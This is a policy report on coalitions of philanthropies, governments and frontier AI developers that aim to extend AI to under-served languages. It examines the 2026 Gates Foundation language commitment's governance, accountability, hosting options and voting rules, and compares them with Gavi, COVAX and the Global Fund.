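# AI access coalitions that include frontier developers: who sets the priorities and who answers for the results

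## What an AI access coalition is and who belongs to the existing ones

An AI access coalition is a joint programme of several organisations that tries to bring artificial intelligence to people it serves poorly, such as those who have no reliable internet connection, cannot afford a subscription, or speak a first language that AI models handle badly. At least two of the members are AI developers or bodies that control one. The other members are usually philanthropies, governments, international agencies, universities and local technology groups. Several of these programmes have started since 2024. The companies in them are often frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models and otherwise compete with one another for customers.

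The largest coalition appears to be the joint commitment on under-represented languages (the "language commitment"), which the Gates Foundation announced in New York on 21 September 2026. About sixty organisations signed it. They share a goal and have given themselves a year to decide how to govern themselves, so for now it is closer to a plan for a coalition than a working one.

A signatory is an organisation or person that signs such a text. The convenor is the organisation that brings the members together and drafts the first text. The Gates Foundation is the convenor for the language commitment. The secretariat is the staff who run a coalition day to day and keep its records.

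### Deals, lobbies and safety bodies

Much of what the press calls a coalition is a deal between two parties. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced one such deal, Horizon 1000, in January 2026. *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million ‘Horizon 1000’ initiative* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes it as a plan to improve health care in Africa with AI, and Reuters' *Anthropic, Gates Foundation launch $200 million partnership for AI in health, education* gives its target, support for 1,000 African clinics and communities by 2028. The $200 million agreement between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation, from May 2026, is also a two-party deal. Each partner in such a deal knows what it owes and to whom. If one delivered nothing, the other would notice and could hold back its own share.

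Pressure to contribute is weaker in a coalition of sixty members than in a partnership of two, because a member that gives little lets down nobody in particular. But a coalition can more easily get competitors to test against the same speech dataset and agree on what counts as good enough, which is hard for two partners even if they can pay for the dataset and publish it themselves. A ministry in Dakar may also prefer negotiating in one forum to negotiating separately with several companies far richer than itself.

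An access coalition has to deliver something to people outside it, whereas a trade association, which also brings rivals together, produces positions on public policy. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), for example, includes Amazon, Google and Meta. When the US State Department launched an access partnership with leading AI companies, SIIA's part was to issue a statement congratulating the department and SIIA's own members. The distinction is less clear in practice because coalition leaders also take political positions. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the language work must continue "full speed ahead" even while some of the largest AI companies urge their industry to slow the development of advanced models.

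An access coalition works on whether people have an AI system at all, while a safety body works on whether the system is fit to use. The Coalition for Health AI (2026), an American nonprofit with more than 3,000 members, describes its mission as building consensus so that health AI is "trusted, secure and safe". It also runs an access programme, so the distinction applies better to programmes than to organisations. (The Clinton Health Access Initiative, which signed the language commitment, is a separate global health body with the same acronym.) The New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, which came out of India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, fall between a safety pledge and an access programme. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that they include a clear but non-binding requirement that model providers evaluate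 their models in many languages. A provider can meet that requirement without sharing a dataset or a budget with anyone.

The Alliance for Inclusive AI (2025) is a borderline case. Three development organisations, BFA Global, Caribou and MSC, founded it in December 2025. They want to reach 100 million people by 2030 and raise $100 million in blended finance, which mixes public or charitable money with commercial investment. No AI developer is among the founders, although they invite technology providers to join. This report leaves the alliance out because the difficulties peculiar to AI access coalitions come from having rival developers as members, since the members able to contribute most also stand to gain most from the choice of languages, datasets and models.

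### The language commitment

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* sets out the goal that within five years, by September 2031, an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak languages under-represented in today's models will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice. That is about two in five people worldwide.

People speak roughly 7,000 languages, and the leading models work well in only a small percentage of them. A low-resource language is one with too little text, speech and test data for AI systems to handle it properly. Even a widely spoken language can be low-resource. Joshua's *Why India's indigenous AI models need better data for regional languages* gives the example of Bhojpuri, which has many speakers in India but too little funding for data collection. The resulting errors can do more harm than awkward phrasing. The Gates Foundation's Goalkeepers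 report, cited by the Associated Press (AP), warns that a model could turn a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her water has broken into a remark about having "thrown away water". Elizabeth Kelly, who leads Anthropic's work with nonprofits and other public-benefit users, acknowledged to the AP that the company's products lag in many African languages.

The signatories say that within the first year they will come together to speed up work in four areas:

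1. An open language layer, meaning shared data that any builder may use under open licences.
2. Honest tracking of progress, through assessments and benchmarks (standard tests on which one can compare systems).
3. Working tools made from the data, in the form of models and applications that builders without large budgets can use.
4. Safe delivery, with respect for privacy, consent and data sovereignty, the control that a community or country keeps over data that come from it.

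Some of this work already exists. Google, for instance, has been funding the collection of more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India through Project Vaani. The Associated Press describes the coalition's method as better coordination of existing efforts, so it will be hard to tell later what the coalition added. Bill Gates told CBS News that the benchmarks would cover quality when people talk about their farming or their school, according to ANI's *Gates Foundation forms global AI coalition to bridge language gap*.

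The wording is less definite about what each signatory will do than about the goal. People "will be able to" use the tools, while the signatories "intend to build a coalition of partners bound by this shared goal". Some partners will create datasets, and others will build benchmarks, put open data into their models or provide funding, but no partner is named for any of these tasks. The signatories promise to report progress "as we achieve milestones" but set no dates, so a missed milestone would not oblige anyone to publish anything.

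The text specifies no sum of money, target for any single signatory, voting rule or penalty. It also does not list the languages it covers or show how its drafters arrived at 3.4 billion, so an outsider cannot recompute the figure or check it in 2031. A week earlier, the Gates Foundation had committed $1 billion to AI for health, education and small farmers, but the joint text allocates none of that to languages.

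This is defensible for an opening statement, since a stricter draft would probably have attracted fewer names. Gates said that the foundation had hoped for 10 organisations and got 60. That could reflect a strong common purpose or a text that commits signatories to almost nothing, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. Gathering the members first could also let African and Indian groups argue over the rules before anyone fixes them, but that depends on how the members use the year.

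### Who signed

The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) gives the number of signatories as 60 but lists 61 names, as many as appear on the page with the joint text. The difference is probably because one signatory, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, is a person and the other 60 are organisations, though the count may instead leave out the Gates Foundation itself. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026), a signatory that campaigns for a multilingual internet, wrote of "more than 40 organizations" in its own announcement, so some signatories may have joined late.

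The table sorts those signatories whose type is reasonably clear.

| Type | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers, or bodies that control one | Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI Foundation |
| Chip, cloud and other technology firms | Amazon, Cassava Technologies, ElevenLabs, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Zoom |
| Philanthropies | Agency Fund, EkStep Foundation, Gates Foundation, Internet Society Foundation, Koita Foundation, Renaissance Philanthropy |
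| Governments, public agencies and international bodies | BHASHINI (India), Ethiopia AI Institute, International Development Research Centre (Canada), Senegal's telecommunications ministry, UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, Unicef, World Bank Group |
| Universities | Indian Institute of Science, Lagos Business School, Lahore University of Management Sciences |
| Local builders and research groups | AI4Bharat, Crane AI Labs, Data Science Nigeria, Digital Umuganda, EqualyzAI, Karya, Lelapa AI, Masakhane, Sarvam, Sunbird |

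That accounts for 36 of the 61. Most of the others run services or networks and would fit in more than one row, including the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Digital Green, Viamo, Wadhwani AI and the AI scaling hubs in Nigeria and Rwanda. Some placements are debatable. Amazon and Microsoft build large models of their own, and Mistral may not belong among the frontier developers. The government row includes BHASHINI, which is under India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology but is also a builder. ANI's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026) reports that BHASHINI's platform handles more than 24 million model runs a day.

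The large AI, cloud and chip firms are a small minority of the members, but that matters little while there is nothing to vote on. These firms own most of what the goal depends on, namely the leading models and the computing power to train them.

In OpenAI's case, the signatory is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The company itself did not sign. The foundation makes grants. Fortune (2026) reports $40.5 million in grants to community nonprofits, announced in December 2025, and the OpenAI Foundation's *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* describes a $100 million commitment to an American health coalition. The foundation can therefore help pay for recordings and benchmarks. Training a model on those recordings, or testing it in Luganda, is the company's job, and the company has made no commitment here. The foundation could press it to do both. The company can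 join such efforts itself, as it did when it partnered with the Gates Foundation in Horizon 1000.

Meta and IBM are missing too. Both belonged to the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which the State Department launched with eight companies in 2024. Of the other six, five signed the language commitment and OpenAI takes part through its foundation. xAI and every Chinese developer, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, are also absent. Their absence matters little for the data, because the open licence lets anyone train on it. It matters more for testing, because nothing commits these companies to run the coalition's benchmarks or publish the results. That could be important in Meta's case, since many people in Africa and India will probably first use an AI assistant inside WhatsApp, which Meta owns.

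### What the signatories have still to decide

Structure, governance and workstreams are to come "over the coming year", or by about September 2027. No charter had appeared in the news by early December 2026. Suzman told the Associated Press that governance details were still under discussion. He said a secretariat would track each signatory's commitments and the Gates Foundation might nudge partners to fill the larger gaps.

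A secretariat can track each signatory's commitments only if each has made some, and the joint text contains none. The signatories either made them in private or have yet to write them. The agency's report also does not name the secretariat's employer. Until there is an agreed structure, the Gates Foundation holds most of the practical power because it convened the group and publishes the text and the list of members. Its nudges will presumably influence small organisations that hope for its grants, but it is harder to see why they would influence Google.

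CODI wrote that it had joined "to hold the industry accountable". It also called on the technologists among the signatories to test their systems on low-resource languages, on funders to treat language as core infrastructure, and on platforms to open access to smaller groups. CODI would not have needed to ask its fellow members to do these things if the text already required them.

### Other programmes

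Several other programmes bear on how to design a coalition, and not all of them meet the definition.

The Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI is an AI access coalition that includes frontier developers. It has eight companies and more than $100 million pledged for computing power, skills and local data in developing countries. LINGUA Africa, an open call for African-language projects, also qualifies. Microsoft launched it with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. PULSE, a programme in which the Coalition for Health AI places licences donated by OpenAI and Anthropic with American public health agencies, qualifies narrowly.

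NextLadder Ventures, a fund of over $1 billion for low-income Americans, does not meet the definition of an AI access coalition. The Ballmer Group's *National Philanthropies Join Forces to Advance Economic Mobility* (2025) names only philanthropic founders, and TechRadar's *A new Bill Gates charity foundation is spending $1bn* mentions a single AI partner, Anthropic. Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative of ten foundations that the MacArthur Foundation helped found, is a useful contrast because none of its founders is an AI developer. Frontier developers attended the meeting that led to the AI Commons for Global Health, but the Clinton Health Access Initiative's *AI Commons for Global Health* (2026) lists only three nonprofits as its launchers, all of which have now signed the language commitment.

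The language commitment also has a forerunner that included no companies. Devex's *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* describes donors from Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada working with the Gates Foundation on the same problem.

### Who sets the priorities, and who answers for the results

Agenda-setting means deciding which problems, people and measures a programme takes up, often before any vote. Suppose a coalition has the money to record speech in only one language this year, and the candidates are Hausa, with tens of millions of speakers in Nigeria and Niger, and Tjwao, which a handful of people in Zimbabwe still speak. Whoever sets the criterion makes the choice, because Hausa wins on the number of people reached and Tjwao wins on which language will soon be impossible to record. LINGUA Africa had 26 projects to award and included both languages.

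The language commitment already has a measure of this kind, a count of the people reached. Speakers are spread so unevenly across the world's 7,000 languages that a few hundred of the larger ones could account for nearly all of the 3.4 billion. The signatories could therefore meet their goal without improving access for speakers of thousands of languages, although the same text refers to serving people "whatever language they speak". There is a good argument for counting people, since it directs money to where it helps the most of them. But the published documents do not show who chose this measure.

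Suppose the coalition picks Hausa. Contractors record the speech, a developer trains an assistant on it, and a clinic in Kano adopts the assistant, which then garbles what a woman in labour says, as in the Malawian example. The developer can say that it had too little data, the contractors that they followed their brief, the clinic that it trusted a benchmark the coalition had endorsed, and the secretariat that it only keeps the records. All of this may be true, but it leaves the woman with nobody to complain to.

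Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. The woman is well placed to judge but cannot impose consequences. The convenor can, at least on the organisations it funds, but it set the goal itself and announced it publicly, so it may be reluctant to publicise a failure. Publishing more would help with explanation but would not give anyone new power to impose consequences.

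### Why vaccines and seeds make useful comparisons

Philanthropies, governments and companies have run joint programmes like this before. Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, has paid for vaccines in poorer countries since 2000, and its board has seats for donor governments, recipient governments and vaccine manufacturers. The Gates Foundation, Unicef and the World Bank hold permanent board seats, and all three signed the language commitment. The Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, which the Gates and Rockefeller foundations started in 2006, promotes improved seed and fertiliser to small farmers. It has now moved into language work with a LINGUA Africa project on voice tools for farmers in Malawi.

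In both cases, people had to decide who sat on the board, how to handle members with something to sell, and which results to count, and critics have since had years to examine those decisions. An AI access coalition has to make the same decisions without a track record of its own. Lessons about boards and money probably carry over better than lessons about delivery, because the products are very different. By the time a vaccine reaches a clinic, it is finished and the World Health Organization has assessed it. The dose is the same in Mali and Malawi, and a ministry can count the children who received it. A developer may change an AI model from one month to the next, the model works better in some languages than in others, and nobody has agreed on what to count in place of vaccinated children.

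The companies' interests also differ from those of vaccine makers, which sell to Gavi and whose aims are clear to everyone on its board. AI developers in access programmes mostly donate usage credits, licences and engineers' time. Anthropic describes its donations as a way to extend AI's benefits "in areas where markets alone will not". In return, donor companies may gain users, habitual use of their products or a foothold with a ministry, but these benefits are harder to see and price than sales. Janet Zhou, a director at the Gates Foundation, told Reuters that some partners and governments have fears about proprietary lock-in and sovereignty.

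Seeds are the closer parallel on this point. A farmer who takes up hybrid seed has to buy it again every season, much as a clinic that builds its work around a donated model will have to pay for it once the credits run out. Farmers and seed companies have also fought over who owns varieties that farmers bred, and speakers of a language may have the same dispute over their recordings. A child who receives a vaccine gives the manufacturer nothing it needs, but the people the language commitment is meant to serve also supply the speech used to make the tools, so neither comparison helps much in that respect.

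## Choosing a host, a legal form and a voting rule

Suppose the signatories of the language commitment want to pay a company in Kano to record 10,000 hours of Hausa. Someone has to sign the contract, and if the company leaks the recordings, someone may have to answer for it in court. The signatories cannot do either as a group, because a joint statement does not create a legal person, which is a body that can own money, employ staff and appear before a judge. They can act separately, put their secretariat inside an existing organisation, or found a new one. An organisation that employs the secretariat and holds its money is called the host, and it matters a good deal whether the host is also the coalition's main funder.

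| Form | Who signs contracts | Who can dismiss the director | Whom a claimant can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal body | Any member, in its own name | The member that employs the director, if there is one | The member that signed or caused the harm |
| Secretariat inside the lead funder | The funder | The funder | The funder |
| Secretariat inside a neutral host | The host | The host, usually after consulting the coalition's board | The host, unless it has legal immunity |
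| Independent legal entity | The entity | Its own board | The entity, unless it has legal immunity |

The details depend on national law and the hosting agreement. In some countries, for instance, a court may hold every member of an unincorporated group liable for what one of them did in the group's name.

### COVAX had no legal body

In April 2020 the European Commission and the Gates Foundation announced the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-Accelerator), a joint effort by the main global health agencies to develop tests, treatments and vaccines and distribute them fairly. Gavi led its vaccine arm, COVAX, together with the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development.

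*COVAX and the rise of the 'super public private partnership'* (Storeng, de Bengy Puyvallée and Stein, 2021) describes COVAX's structure about a year after it began. COVAX had no board or budget of its own. Donors paid the lead agencies instead, and by June 2021 Gavi had received 80% of the money and CEPI 13%. Gavi was also the legal administrator of the COVAX Facility, the pool through which countries bought vaccines, according to Itad's *Evaluating the effectiveness of Covid-19 vaccine delivery by the COVAX initiative*. The board chairs of Gavi and CEPI chaired COVAX's main decision-making meeting and formally answered to their own boards. A government that thought COVAX had failed it could complain to Gavi, but it could not vote out the people who ran COVAX as a whole.

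Storeng and her co-authors counted 31 sub-committees and working groups in COVAX, with 464 named people, of whom 63 (14%) represented governments. Four in five of those 63 came from the richer countries that paid for their own vaccines. Sixteen people represented charities or civil society. Some organisations appeared two or three times. The Gates Foundation, for example, was a partner in the ACT-Accelerator, Gavi and CEPI. The language commitment could have the same overlaps, because Google has signed it and Google's charitable arm already funds LINGUA Africa along with the Gates Foundation.

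This arrangement was quick to set up, but it delivered far fewer doses than planned. The first doses arrived in Ghana in February 2021, less than three months after Britain began vaccinating, and 42 days later COVAX had reached more than 100 countries. It originally aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but by June it had distributed 89 million, less than 5%. According to *Covid-19 Vaccines Global Access (COVAX)*, its organisers cut the target to 1.4 billion and passed one billion, about half the original aim, on 15 January 2022, two weeks after the deadline.

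Storeng and her co-authors blame COVAX's design for its shortfall in doses. Members were free to buy vaccines for themselves, and by November 2020 high- and upper-middle-income countries had reserved 3.8 billion doses. European governments helped to launch COVAX but then bought through their own joint scheme, which barred its members from striking separate deals. COVAX had no such rule and no means of enforcing one. The argument is convincing on this point, but an incorporated COVAX would have had the same trouble unless its members had also given up their right to buy elsewhere, and the rich ones would probably have refused to join on those terms. A different legal form also would not have helped when the Serum Institute of India, COVAX's main supplier, diverted doses to India's own epidemic. The lack of a legal body seems to be a better explanation of who answered for the shortfall than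 of why it happened.

The 2022 external evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator supports this reading. Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’* reports that almost two-thirds of survey respondents would not repeat the ACT-Accelerator's operating model. They complained of too little accountability and too little say for poorer countries. The evaluators found that the emphasis on speed and on using existing agencies had "compromised accountability and transparency". Respondents still gave COVAX 7.5 out of 10 for improving access in the 92 poorer countries it subsidised, the highest rating in the survey. COVAX had delivered 1.72 billion doses by 15 September 2022.

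The survey drew only 71 responses, according to the Norwegian government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*, so "almost two-thirds" means fewer than 50 people. The evaluators also conducted more than 100 interviews. Norway and South Africa, which commissioned the evaluation, also co-chaired the ACT-Accelerator's advisory council. The evaluators had three months, and WHO's *External Evaluation of the Access To COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A)* (2022) notes that an updated version corrected some factual errors. Still, a separate review a year earlier had similar findings. According to Devex's *A review says ACT-A should continue. Experts say changes are needed*, some outsiders could not tell where the ACT-Accelerator's responsibility "began and ended".

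The language commitment currently has the same form as COVAX, with a convenor and a list of members but no legal entity of its own. Like the rich governments in COVAX, any developer can make deals outside the coalition. A ministry offered its own language deal may well prefer that to waiting for a committee. A legal entity would not prevent this, but it would at least give the members one place to write down what they owe the coalition before they do business outside it.

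### Hosting by the funder or by a neutral body

The Gates Foundation is the obvious host for the language secretariat, since it already has the staff and the money. But the director would then be an employee of the foundation. Beasley (2022), in *What do the Gates Foundation governance changes mean?*, reported that the bylaws for the foundation's new board appeared to leave the final say with its co-chairs, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates, and French Gates has since left. If a research group in Kampala thought the secretariat was going easy on Google or favouring the foundation's grantees, it would have to complain to the foundation itself. The one clear advantage for outsiders is that the foundation could pay a claimant who won in court.

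The Gates Foundation's money made Gavi possible, but Unicef hosted Gavi's small secretariat. Klabbers (2025), in *The Private Sector and Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance*, describes how the foundation guaranteed $750 million over five years in 1999, when Gavi was an unincorporated partnership. The grant went to a separate American charity with its own staff and its own board of private individuals. Gavi's board set the strategy and the charity's board decided what to pay for. Conflicts of interest were fairly rare on Gavi's board, because its votes did not directly move money to anyone on the board. In 2009 the two boards merged into one, which governed a new Swiss foundation that took over the staff from Unicef. Conflicts of interest then became a more prominent problem, because the people who set the strategy now controlled the money too.

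WHO played a similar part for the Global Fund, which pays for programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. WHO provided the fund's administrative and financial services from its start in January 2002. When it left, the Global Fund (2008) acknowledged that these services had enabled it to pay for its first programmes within a year. Both sides had meant the arrangement to be temporary, but it lasted almost seven years.

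A host also brings its own rules. Some of these help, because a new secretariat has no investigators of its own. Aidspan's *Investigation of Global Fund Secretariat* records that when the Global Fund's leaders faced allegations about their secretariat, they referred the matter to WHO's internal oversight office because they had not yet set up an inspector general. Other rules limit the commitments a coalition can make. Unicef cannot sign a long-term purchase contract unless the money is already in its bank account, which made it less useful to Gavi when Gavi wanted to promise manufacturers several years of orders. A language coalition that wanted to promise a Senegalese recording company four years of work could run into a similar rule.

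Leaving a host is slow. The Global Fund's board decided in November 2007 to end its administrative services agreement with WHO on 31 December 2008. In April 2008 it accepted WHO's offer to keep running human resources services, on WHO's pay scale, until September 2009 at the latest, according to the Global Fund's *Transition from Administrative Services* (2008). An internal audit three months before the move found that success depended heavily on whether staff accepted their new grades, pay and pensions. The Global Fund's *Managing the risks involved in phasing out the Administrative Services Agreement* (2008) warned that managers could do more to explain these changes to staff. The fund had several hundred staff by then. A language secretariat of ten could move far more easily, which is a reason to fix the departure date at the start.

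An independent entity can still be hard to sue. The Global Fund has privileges and immunities similar to those of UN bodies in Switzerland and the United States, and Gavi has them in Switzerland. UN agencies such as Unicef also generally have immunity from national courts, so a UN host would protect the coalition from lawsuits by many of the people it is meant to serve. Immunity makes sense for a fund that has to work in countries with hostile courts, but it is much harder to justify for a body that distributes voice recordings and private companies' software. The founders of an AI access coalition could register an ordinary nonprofit without immunity, or choose a host that has none.

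An independent entity bears these costs, but its director works for the coalition's own board. Under the Global Fund's bylaws (2022), the board appoints the executive director for four years and can replace that person. The Global Fund's secretariat signs the grant agreements. A Swiss federal supervisor oversees the foundation, receives its audit report and must consent to its dissolution. Gavi's *Report to the Board* (2017) notes that the supervisor must also confirm changes to Gavi's statutes. If the Global Fund closed, its assets would go back to the donors for similar purposes. That is reasonable for cash, but the founders of a language coalition would need a different clause for its recordings.

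The language commitment would probably do best under a neutral host for two or three years, with its own board from the first day and a written exit date. The UN agencies and the World Bank among its signatories know how to host, but their legal immunity is a drawback. A university or a public research funder such as Canada's International Development Research Centre might be a better host.

### Who sits on the boards of Gavi and the Global Fund

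Both boards use constituency seats. A constituency seat belongs to a group, such as donor governments or aid charities, and the group chooses who fills it. The table counts only voting seats.

| Seats | Gavi | Global Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Donor governments | 5 | 8 |
| Recipient governments | 5 | 7 |
| International agencies | 3 | 0 |
| Foundations | 1 | 1 |
| Companies | 2 | 1 |
| Charities and affected communities | 1 | 3 |
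| Research institutes | 1 | 0 |
| Independent individuals | 9 | 0 |
| Total votes | 27 | 20 |

Gavi's three agency seats belong to Unicef, the World Bank and WHO, and its foundation seat to the Gates Foundation. Vaccine makers from industrialised countries hold one company seat and those from developing countries the other. The chief executive attends without a vote. The nine independent members serve in their personal capacity. Gavi says they have no professional connection to its work and bring impartiality and skills such as auditing and fundraising. An AI coalition could use independent seats for people who understand cloud contracts but don't work for a cloud company.

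The Global Fund's board has no independent voting members. Seven seats go to developing-country governments, one for each WHO region and a second for Africa. The United States, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom each have their own donor seat, and the other donors share seats. Canada, for example, shares one with Switzerland and Australia, according to the Global Fund's *Constituencies*. One of the three charity seats goes to a representative who is living with HIV/AIDS or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria. Eight more people attend without a vote, including the chair, the vice-chair, the executive director and representatives of WHO and UNAIDS.

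At the Global Fund, all the private foundations share one board seat, whereas the Gates Foundation has its own permanent seat on Gavi's board. The Global Fund's arrangement suits an AI coalition better because it stops any one funder from holding a seat forever simply for having joined first, although big funders will like it less.

The Global Fund's members try to reach consensus. If they fail, any voting member can call a vote, and the 20 votes then divide into two groups of ten. One group holds the eight donor seats, the private-sector seat and the foundation seat. The other holds the seven developing-country governments and the three charity and community seats. A motion passes only with two-thirds of those present in each group. With everyone present, that means seven votes in each, so four members of either group can block a motion. Neither donors nor recipients can therefore choose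 programmes or spend money without the other's support. The chair and vice-chair come from different groups, which swap the two posts every three years.

The company seat is in the same group as the donors. Drafters of an AI coalition's charter could copy this, reasoning that developers and foundations both contribute resources and want results in return. If the developers had their own group, they could veto the coalition's decisions.

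The same balance makes it hard to add members. When more governments began to donate, the Global Fund could not add a donor vote without upsetting the ten-to-ten split. According to Aidspan, the board's interim solution was to take a non-voting seat reserved for a Swiss citizen living in Switzerland and give it to public donors that had each pledged at least $10 million and had no voting seat. An AI coalition would face the same problem sooner, because the leading developers change quickly. If Meta or DeepSeek wanted to join in 2028, the members would have to decide which company gave up a seat.

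Drafters sometimes drop the two-group vote. The founding framework of the Global Community Engagement and Resilience Fund (GCERF), a Geneva fund for local work against violent extremism, suggested a two-group vote much like the Global Fund's. In GCERF's *Governance Documents Part 1* (2015), the secretariat instead proposed that a simple majority of the voting members present should decide, at least initially, "for the sake of simplicity".

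### Who fills the seats

A seat for recipient countries is only useful if someone from those countries holds it. Global Health 50/50, in *Boards for All?* (2022), looked up the gender and nationality of the 2,014 board members of 146 organisations active in global health. Americans held 44% of the seats and Britons 7%. Nationals of low- and middle-income countries held 25%, including the 2.5% of all seats held by nationals of low-income countries. Women from low- and middle-income countries held 9% of the seats, though they make up 42% of the world's population.

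Nationals of high-income countries held 82% of the 123 board seats at the 11 philanthropic funders in the study, compared with roughly three-quarters across the whole sample. People from low-income countries held four of the funders' seats. Global Health 50/50's follow-up, *Gaining ground?* (2024), found that many boards were slightly more diverse than in 2022 and that nationals of low-income countries held 5% of nonprofit seats. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 2.5%, which also covered companies.

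The sample includes companies and foundations that never claimed to represent anyone, as well as partnerships. Nationality is also only a rough guide to whose interests a person has in mind. A Nigerian executive at Google would improve the count without giving Hausa speakers a vote, while a Kenyan professor at an American university who has spent 20 years on Kikuyu speech data might represent Kikuyu speakers well. Still, the figures show what tends to happen when nobody reserves seats. Of the 111 organisations for which the researchers could find rules on board composition, only 23 had a target for gender parity, and even fewer had measures on regional diversity or affected communities.

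NextLadder Ventures, the American fund for low-income workers, has a simpler plan. Observer reported in July 2025 that its board would have three independent members and one representative from each funder. Its backers include four foundations and the hedge-fund manager John Overdeck, so the funders would have at least four votes to three, enough to decide any question by simple majority. The plan reserves no seat for the people the fund serves. Anthropic, the fund's first AI partner, supplies Claude subscriptions, credits and technical support but is not listed as a funder, so it would get no seat either. Leaving Anthropic off the board is a sensible way to keep a supplier out of decisions about its own products, but this is easier when the money comes from elsewhere, and in the language commitment the developers are likely to be both suppliers and contributors.

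### A board of twelve

Suppose developers hold four seats on a 12-seat coalition board, funders hold three, and governments and language communities hold five. A simple majority is seven votes, so the developers and funders can together pass anything. They could spend the year's budget on the ten languages with the most speakers even if the other five members all voted against it. Those five would need two more votes to pass anything themselves.

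If the coalition adds a rule that at least three of those five must also agree, the developers and funders have to win over three of them. In return, the five might ask for two of the smaller languages or for a say over who keeps the recordings. Three of the five and the four developers can then pass a motion against all three funders, who may not have expected that when they agreed to pay. If governments hold three of the five seats, their votes alone meet the new requirement, and the two language communities can still lose every time. Drafters who want the communities' consent have to require it separately.

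For comparison, the table adds a stricter version in which members vote in groups of seven and five, and a motion needs two-thirds of each group. The last column shows how strict each rule is by giving the chance that a motion would pass if every member voted by tossing a coin.

| Rule | Fewest votes that can pass a motion | Who can block it | Coin-toss chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 7, from anyone | Any six members | 39% |
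| Simple majority, with three of the five | 7, including three of the five | Any six members, or any three of the five | 31% |
| Two-thirds of each group | 9, five from the larger group and four from the smaller | Any three of the seven, or any two of the five | 4% |

The extra rule can cause deadlock. Suppose the developers and funders all favour a proposal, and each of the other five members independently has a 70% chance of supporting it. The proposal always passes under a simple majority. If at least three of the five must also agree, it passes about 84% of the time, or half the time if each is only 50% likely to agree. If all five must agree, it fails about five times in six even at 70%, so a limited consent rule can be workable where unanimity is not. These figures probably overstate the deadlock among people who meet often, because members bargain before they vote, and understate it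 on subjects where the five vote as a bloc.

When a board is deadlocked, a developer can go ahead on its own with the languages it prefers, as the rich governments did with vaccines, but a village radio station that hoped to have its language recorded has no such alternative. The five can stop the coalition from acting but not the companies, so a veto gives them less power than it appears to.

The board could soften this by keeping the extra rule for a few decisions, such as the choice of languages, the budget, the data licence and the hiring or dismissal of the director, and deciding the rest by ordinary majority. It could also agree in advance what happens when a vote fails. For example, existing recording projects could keep their funding for another year. The Global Fund has a similar rule for business that does not need a meeting. A motion can pass unless four members of one voting group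 object, but a motion to refuse funding passes unless four members of each group object.

The voting rule should also cover absences. If "three of the five" means three of all five, whether or not they attend, a minister who misses the call is in effect voting against. The Global Fund counts only those present and requires a majority of each group to attend.

### Small boards

The founders of the big health partnerships wanted speed. They designed the partnerships as lean networks with a clear objective, at a time when critics thought WHO too political and bureaucratic (de Bengy Puyvallée, 2024, *From stockpiles to COVAX*). In 2012 Gavi's executive committee shrank to 11 people after vaccine manufacturers gave up their seat on it, though they stayed on the full board. The board's chair said the change would simplify discussions and decisions (Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy, 2012, *GAVI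 “strengthens governance structure”*).

CEPI has the leanest structure of the three. Its 2023 articles provide for 12 voting members, only four of whom represent investors. The board itself elects the other eight, who are independents. The WHO representative, the chief executive and the heads of two advisory groups may attend and speak but not vote (CEPI, 2023). Members of such a board can vote without consulting a national government, but a board that elects its own majority answers to very few people. Ravelo (2022) reported that a 2022 review recommended adding representatives of civil society and of low- and middle-income countries.

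Speed matters more for AI than for vaccines. The Global Fund's board must meet at least twice a year, and a developer can release and retire a model between two meetings. A board of 28 that votes on which model clinics should use will often be voting on one that has already been replaced. The full board should instead set the priorities and conditions, and a smaller committee should apply them month by month. Under the Global Fund's rules, the chair and vice-chair can act together between meetings when something is urgent, but they must notify the board immediately and explain why it could not wait. Because the two come from different voting groups, both groups have a voice in urgent decisions, although the chair decides alone if they disagree.

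### What competition law allows

Competition law limits what rival companies in a coalition may agree on, whatever the coalition's legal form or voting rule. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union contains a similar ban, with an exemption for agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm and reach consumers. Nigeria, India and many other countries have their own competition statutes. A charitable purpose is not in itself a defence, and involving a foundation or a ministry does not usually make an agreement lawful.

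Much of what the language commitment proposes looks safe under competition law. Competitors may generally fund a shared dataset, especially one that outsiders can use on the same terms, and they may agree on a benchmark. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat standard-setting as normally harmless if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to adopt the standard, and others can access it on fair terms. American courts weigh the benefits and harms of joint research and standard-setting, and a 1984 statute, which Congress later widened, lowers the potential damages for companies that notify the authorities first. In December 2024, however, the two American competition agencies withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had given companies official examples.

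Agreements on price are the clearest danger. If several developers agreed to give clinics the same discount, or to end free access after the same two years, they would be fixing a price, even if it was a generous one. Each company should therefore decide its own donation. Members should not agree to boycott a supplier, and a benchmark that only members could use might harm non-members.

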